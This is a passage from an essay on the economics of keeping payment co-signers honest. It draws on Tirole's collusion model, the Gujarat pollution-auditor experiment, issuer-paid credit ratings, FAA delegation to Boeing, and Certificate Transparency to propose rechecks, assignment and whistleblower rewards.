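The standard economic model of this problem comes from Tirole's 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, which was revised and published in a journal in 1986. In the model, an owner can't watch a worker, so they hire a supervisor. In one of Tirole's examples, the worker makes parts, and a production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faulty parts to the owner. The owner has to pay the worker before learning the parts' true quality.

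If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a fixed wage keeps the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. The owner can then use the engineer's reports to pay the worker less for faulty parts. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both gain if the engineer reports fewer faults and they share the worker's extra pay. In the extreme case, where the owner can observe only that the parts arrived, the engineer's reports are worthless, so the owner wouldn't hire an engineer.

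In the 1986 version, the supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easier than the worker admits. The supervisor can show the proof to the owner or pretend to have found nothing, but can't forge it. The worker will pay up to the value of the secret for the supervisor's silence. The owner can prevent the deal by offering a reward for the proof that is worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker's best offer. If silence is worth $1,000 to the worker, a $1,000 reward is always enough. If the worker can offer only favours, which the supervisor values at $600, a $600 reward is enough. The owner can also make silence worth less to the worker by tying less of the worker's pay to the report.

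Tirole argues that most hidden rewards are favours, because cash payments are easier to prove. For example, a defence contractor may give a job to an official it has dealt with, and can always say it hired the official for talent. Long relationships make such bargains easier to keep, which may be why some organisations move their supervisors around or bring in consultants. The worker also has an advantage over the owner in enforcing a bargain with the supervisor, because the worker often knows what the supervisor saw.

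The model also explains why organisations rely on rigid rules, which leave a supervisor fewer decisions that a bribe could influence. A co-signer that approves payments only to accounts the supplier has confirmed by phone is harder to corrupt than one that judges whether a consulting fee is reasonable, but it will also approve a bribe to a real consultant who has confirmed the account.

In the case of a forged invoice, the company is the owner in Tirole's model and has good reason to reward a co-signer that exposes the fraud. With a bribe, the company is in the worker's position, and it also pays the co-signer, which is the supervisor. Competitors, the public and others who need the truth have no contract with the co-signer, so somebody would have to pay the reward on their behalf.

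A company could also pay the co-signer not to investigate. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* and find that the owner can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Calling a supplier probably meets that condition, but investigating a consultant's owners probably doesn't.

### When a wrongful approval pays

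Let *B* be what the co-signer gains from a wrongful approval, *q* the chance that someone detects it, *P* the penalty and *V* the future business it would then lose. Looking only at money, the approval pays when

*B* > *q*(*P* + *V*).

Suppose *B* is $600,000 and *P* + *V* is $5 million. The approval is profitable if *q* is 5%, because the expected cost is $250,000, but not if *q* is 15%, which raises the expected cost to $750,000. The break-even value of *q* is 12%.

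A fraudster could not profitably offer a co-signer $600,000 for help in stealing $240,000. But a company could offer that much if the bribe would win it a large contract. A client could create the same financial incentive without offering anything, because the co-signer fears losing the client's next ten years of business, which are worth the same amount.

A liability cap lowers *P*, and *V* is small if clients have no other co-signer. A reward for reporting discourages the approval only if it covers the remaining gain, *B* − *q*(*P* + *V*). The reward must be at least $350,000 when *q* is 5%, and no reward is needed when *q* is 15%.

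A fixed penalty also deters a series of wrongful approvals less well than a single one. Suppose each approval has an independent 15% chance of detection, but the co-signer pays the $5 million only once, however many are detected. Four approvals bring in $2.4 million, and the chance that at least one is detected is about 48%, so the expected penalty is $2.39 million. The series is slightly profitable, although a single approval wouldn't be. The penalty should therefore rise with the number of wrongful approvals.

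Requiring more signers makes a bribe more expensive, unless the extra signers are already part of the deal. Schrock acknowledges that distinct signers can still collude. The receipts list everyone who signed, which makes collusion riskier, but Schrock forbids sellers from claiming that the receipts make it impossible.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on changing a reviewer's incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator.

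The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

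The sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly put 233 in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
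3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-inspected a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two groups:

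| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to re-inspection | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over true compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported figures just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, which made factories look legal without looking suspiciously clean. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

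Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories where the researchers had assigned them. So the reform didn't work merely by selecting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed factories was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases in which a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases just above it.

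Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't separate the effect of each part. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but they didn't assign that change at random. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the engineers started colluding with the auditors.

### What co-signers could copy

All four parts could be adapted for co-signers. A bank or public body could assign the co-signer, a levy on operators could fund its pay, another firm could recheck a sample of its approvals, and the results could affect how much the co-signer is paid. In the bribery calculation, if the second firm rechecked 20% of approvals and recognised three-quarters of the wrongful ones it checked, *q* would be 15%, enough to deter the $600,000 deal. If it recognised only a quarter of them, *q* would be 5% and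 the deal would still be profitable. Rechecks therefore work much better against misdirected payments than against well-documented bribes.

A factory is also easier to recheck than a payment. Ten days later, the second engineer can measure the same pollutant at the same chimney with the same equipment. The second co-signer can phone the supplier again, but if the account was a fraudster's, the money may be gone. If the first co-signer refused the payment, there will be no loss to show whether it was right. The accuracy score has to count wrongful refusals as well, or co-signers could earn their bonus by refusing anything doubtful.

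Pollution violations were also common, with more than 40% of true readings in the old system over the limit, so a small sample revealed a lot. If 0.5% of payments are harmful, a co-signer that approved all of 1,000 requests would let through five harmful ones. Checking a random 20% of those approvals would miss all five about a third of the time. A supervisor would need to collect results over several years, concentrate on risky payments, or add test cases.

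Finally, factories kept operating while the regulator read the auditors' reports and decided what to do. But a co-signer's approval releases the money, so a lenient approval does harm before anyone can review it. This is a reason to delay the riskiest payments until after the recheck.

### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for ratings through subscriptions. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

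Before S&P changed its model, Moody's gave higher ratings. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, which eliminated the difference. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating, as one would expect if S&P was trying to please clients.

The higher ratings may have been just as accurate, because an issuer may share more private information with an agency it pays. Other research found that issuer-paid agencies became relatively better at predicting default after the change. A co-signer could benefit similarly, since a company may show more of its contracts to a firm it has chosen. A supervisor would therefore have to compare a lenient co-signer's approvals with what happened later before concluding that the co-signer was favoring its clients.

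Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which investor-paid ratings favoured the positions clients held, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduced the bias. If banks paid for co-signatures, co-signers might give too much weight to the banks' losses and too little to delays for suppliers.

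Ratings that few people see may be worse. American life insurers hold many bonds with "private-letter" ratings, which the agencies don't publish. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia Business School found that these ratings systematically understated risk, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). The Royal Gazette reported that private ratings were two to three steps higher than public ratings for bonds with the same risk of loss. A bond privately rated BBB, which is investment grade, was about as risky as one publicly rated just below investment grade.

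One of the main agencies rejects these findings, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. The study's data also didn't identify which agency issued each rating. But the result is plausible because a higher rating can reduce the capital an insurer has to hold, so the borrower and the insurer may both prefer a generous rating. Similarly, in a bribe, the company and the recipient both want the co-signer to approve, and nobody else can object if the co-signature is confidential.

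### Boeing's engineers and the aviation regulator

Rating agencies are separate from the companies they rate, but in American aviation the manufacturer's own employees do part of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify each new aircraft design, but it lets engineers at large manufacturers check much of the design on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these engineers and paid their salaries. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

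The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that engineers working on the FAA's behalf had several times failed to pass on important safety information. It also described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the engineers who replied perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

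These engineers' careers depended on the company they were checking, so nobody needed to bribe them. The FAA also had too few people to notice what Boeing left out. A 2020 law now requires the FAA to approve each engineer who acts on its behalf and forbids manufacturers from interfering with that engineer's work.

Delegation can be reasonable. American regulators relied on it for decades, partly because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and flying became much safer during that time. A company's controller likewise knows its suppliers best, but shouldn't count as an outside signer just because a bank or regulator has granted them a title.

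The regulator of co-signers could come to depend on the firms it supervises, as the FAA has. If its staff can't read an agent's logs or test a co-signer's software themselves, they will have to ask those firms what the results mean.

### How public logs expose bad certificates

Web security has a way to catch wrongful approvals without trusting the approver. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that web address. Firms called certificate authorities sign these statements. The browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its list, so one bad authority can endanger every site.

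In July 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the connections of people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but didn't tell the public. The public learned of the false Google certificate in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had its own list of acceptable keys for Google sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

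Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, which works as follows:

1. The certificate authority sends each new certificate to public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within 24 hours.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't come with enough of these promises. Chrome has required this for new certificates since 2018.
4. Website owners search the logs for certificates in their names that they didn't request.

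The log's keeper can't delete an entry unnoticed, because every entry affects a hash of the whole log and other people keep copies of earlier hashes. But the keeper could still show different versions to different people, so Schrock recommends that independent witnesses sign or compare these hashes.

In 2015, Google found through the logs that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission, and Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether. But the logs help only if somebody checks them. Over about 18 months, a Croatian authority issued a dozen unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a popular service. The certificates were in the logs, yet Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025.

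Co-signers could log every new or changed account they approve for a supplier. A supplier that saw an unfamiliar account under its name could report it, and if the bank held the $240,000 for a day, the report might come in time to stop the payment. The log shouldn't reveal the company's suppliers to competitors, so each entry would need to be readable only by the supplier concerned.

This wouldn't expose a bribe, because a consultant who receives one has no reason to complain, whereas Google objects to a false Google certificate.

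### Assignment or the operator's choice

The United States has considered assigning reviewers for credit ratings. After agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later failed, Congress added Section 939F to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The section required the SEC to study the problem and then set up a system that would stop issuers of complex securities from choosing who gives the initial rating. According to *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a summary by the law firm Chapman and Cutler, the SEC had to introduce assignment unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better.

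The SEC's December 2012 report discussed assignment, changes to an existing disclosure programme, and other ways of paying agencies. It recommended a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC held one in 2013, but no assignment system followed. Gujarat shows that a regulator can run such a system on a small scale, but imposing one on an established industry can be hard, as it was in the American case.

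Letting the operator choose its co-signer has advantages. Co-signers compete on speed and price, and a company that wants to avoid paying fraudsters will look for a careful one. Assignment removes that competition and gives power to whoever makes the assignments. An assigned firm also has to learn the client's business, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit complex work.

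As a compromise, a bank could draw a co-signer at random from a panel of five for each request. If one of the five is corrupt, a request has a 20% chance of going to that firm. If the company can withdraw each refused request and draw again, the chance rises to 49% over three attempts, which is another reason to keep earlier refusals with the case. The company must also be unable to remove panel members for refusing. Even then, it could try to bribe a seemingly honest firm after the draw, because it will know which firm is asking the questions.

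Whether a company should choose its own co-signer or have one assigned depends on who a bad approval would harm. A company can reasonably choose the co-signer that checks for forged invoices, because it bears the loss itself. In Gujarat, the factories gained from false reports while other people lived with the pollution. Bribes also benefit the company and harm others, so assigning the co-signer for those payments is justified despite the drawbacks.

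Assigned co-signers need to be paid from a pooled fund, because a company that could still negotiate the fee could punish them by paying less or late. But a fixed fee gives co-signers no reason to look carefully, so the fund needs to combine it with rechecks.

### Tests, rotation, refusal rates and rewards

Planted invoices are good at finding careless reviewers but not corrupt ones, because a company that colludes with its co-signer can reveal which requests are tests. To avoid this, the supervisor would need to plant them without telling the company's management, or pose as a client. A fake client could hint that it will send more business if its first doubtful payment goes through. Some police forces test their own officers in a similar way.

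Rotating reviewers limits gradual deference, and Tirole's model supports rotation because hidden bargains are harder to maintain in short relationships. But Gujarat limited audit firms to three consecutive years at a factory, and false reporting was still routine. The factory also chose the next auditor, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency. Rotation also removes a reviewer who knows which suppliers are normal. Keeping the firm but changing the individual reviewer every few years would preserve more of that knowledge.

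Publishing refusal rates could help a company that wants to pay bribes find the most lenient co-signer. The rates would be more useful to a supervisor that could compare one co-signer's rates across its clients. If a co-signer refuses 3% of risky payments from small clients but only 0.5% of similar payments from its largest client, it should have to explain the difference. The public could instead see how each co-signer performed in tests and rechecks.

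Rewards for reporting may work best when they go to employees. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At those rates, a co-signer's employee who reported a bribe that led to a $20 million penalty could receive at least $2 million. With a one-in-four chance of success, the report would be worth at least $500,000 on average. If the co-signer earned $600,000 from the approval and split it equally among five people who knew about the bribe, each would get $120,000.

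The SEC generally excludes people who learn of wrongdoing through audit or compliance work from whistleblower awards, with some exceptions, so a similar scheme for co-signers would have to state that their staff are eligible. It would also have to discourage reviewers from approving a suspicious payment so that they can report a larger crime later. Rewarding reviewers for evidence they submit with a refusal, after an independent party confirms it, would remove that temptation and make it harder to profit from accusing an honest client.
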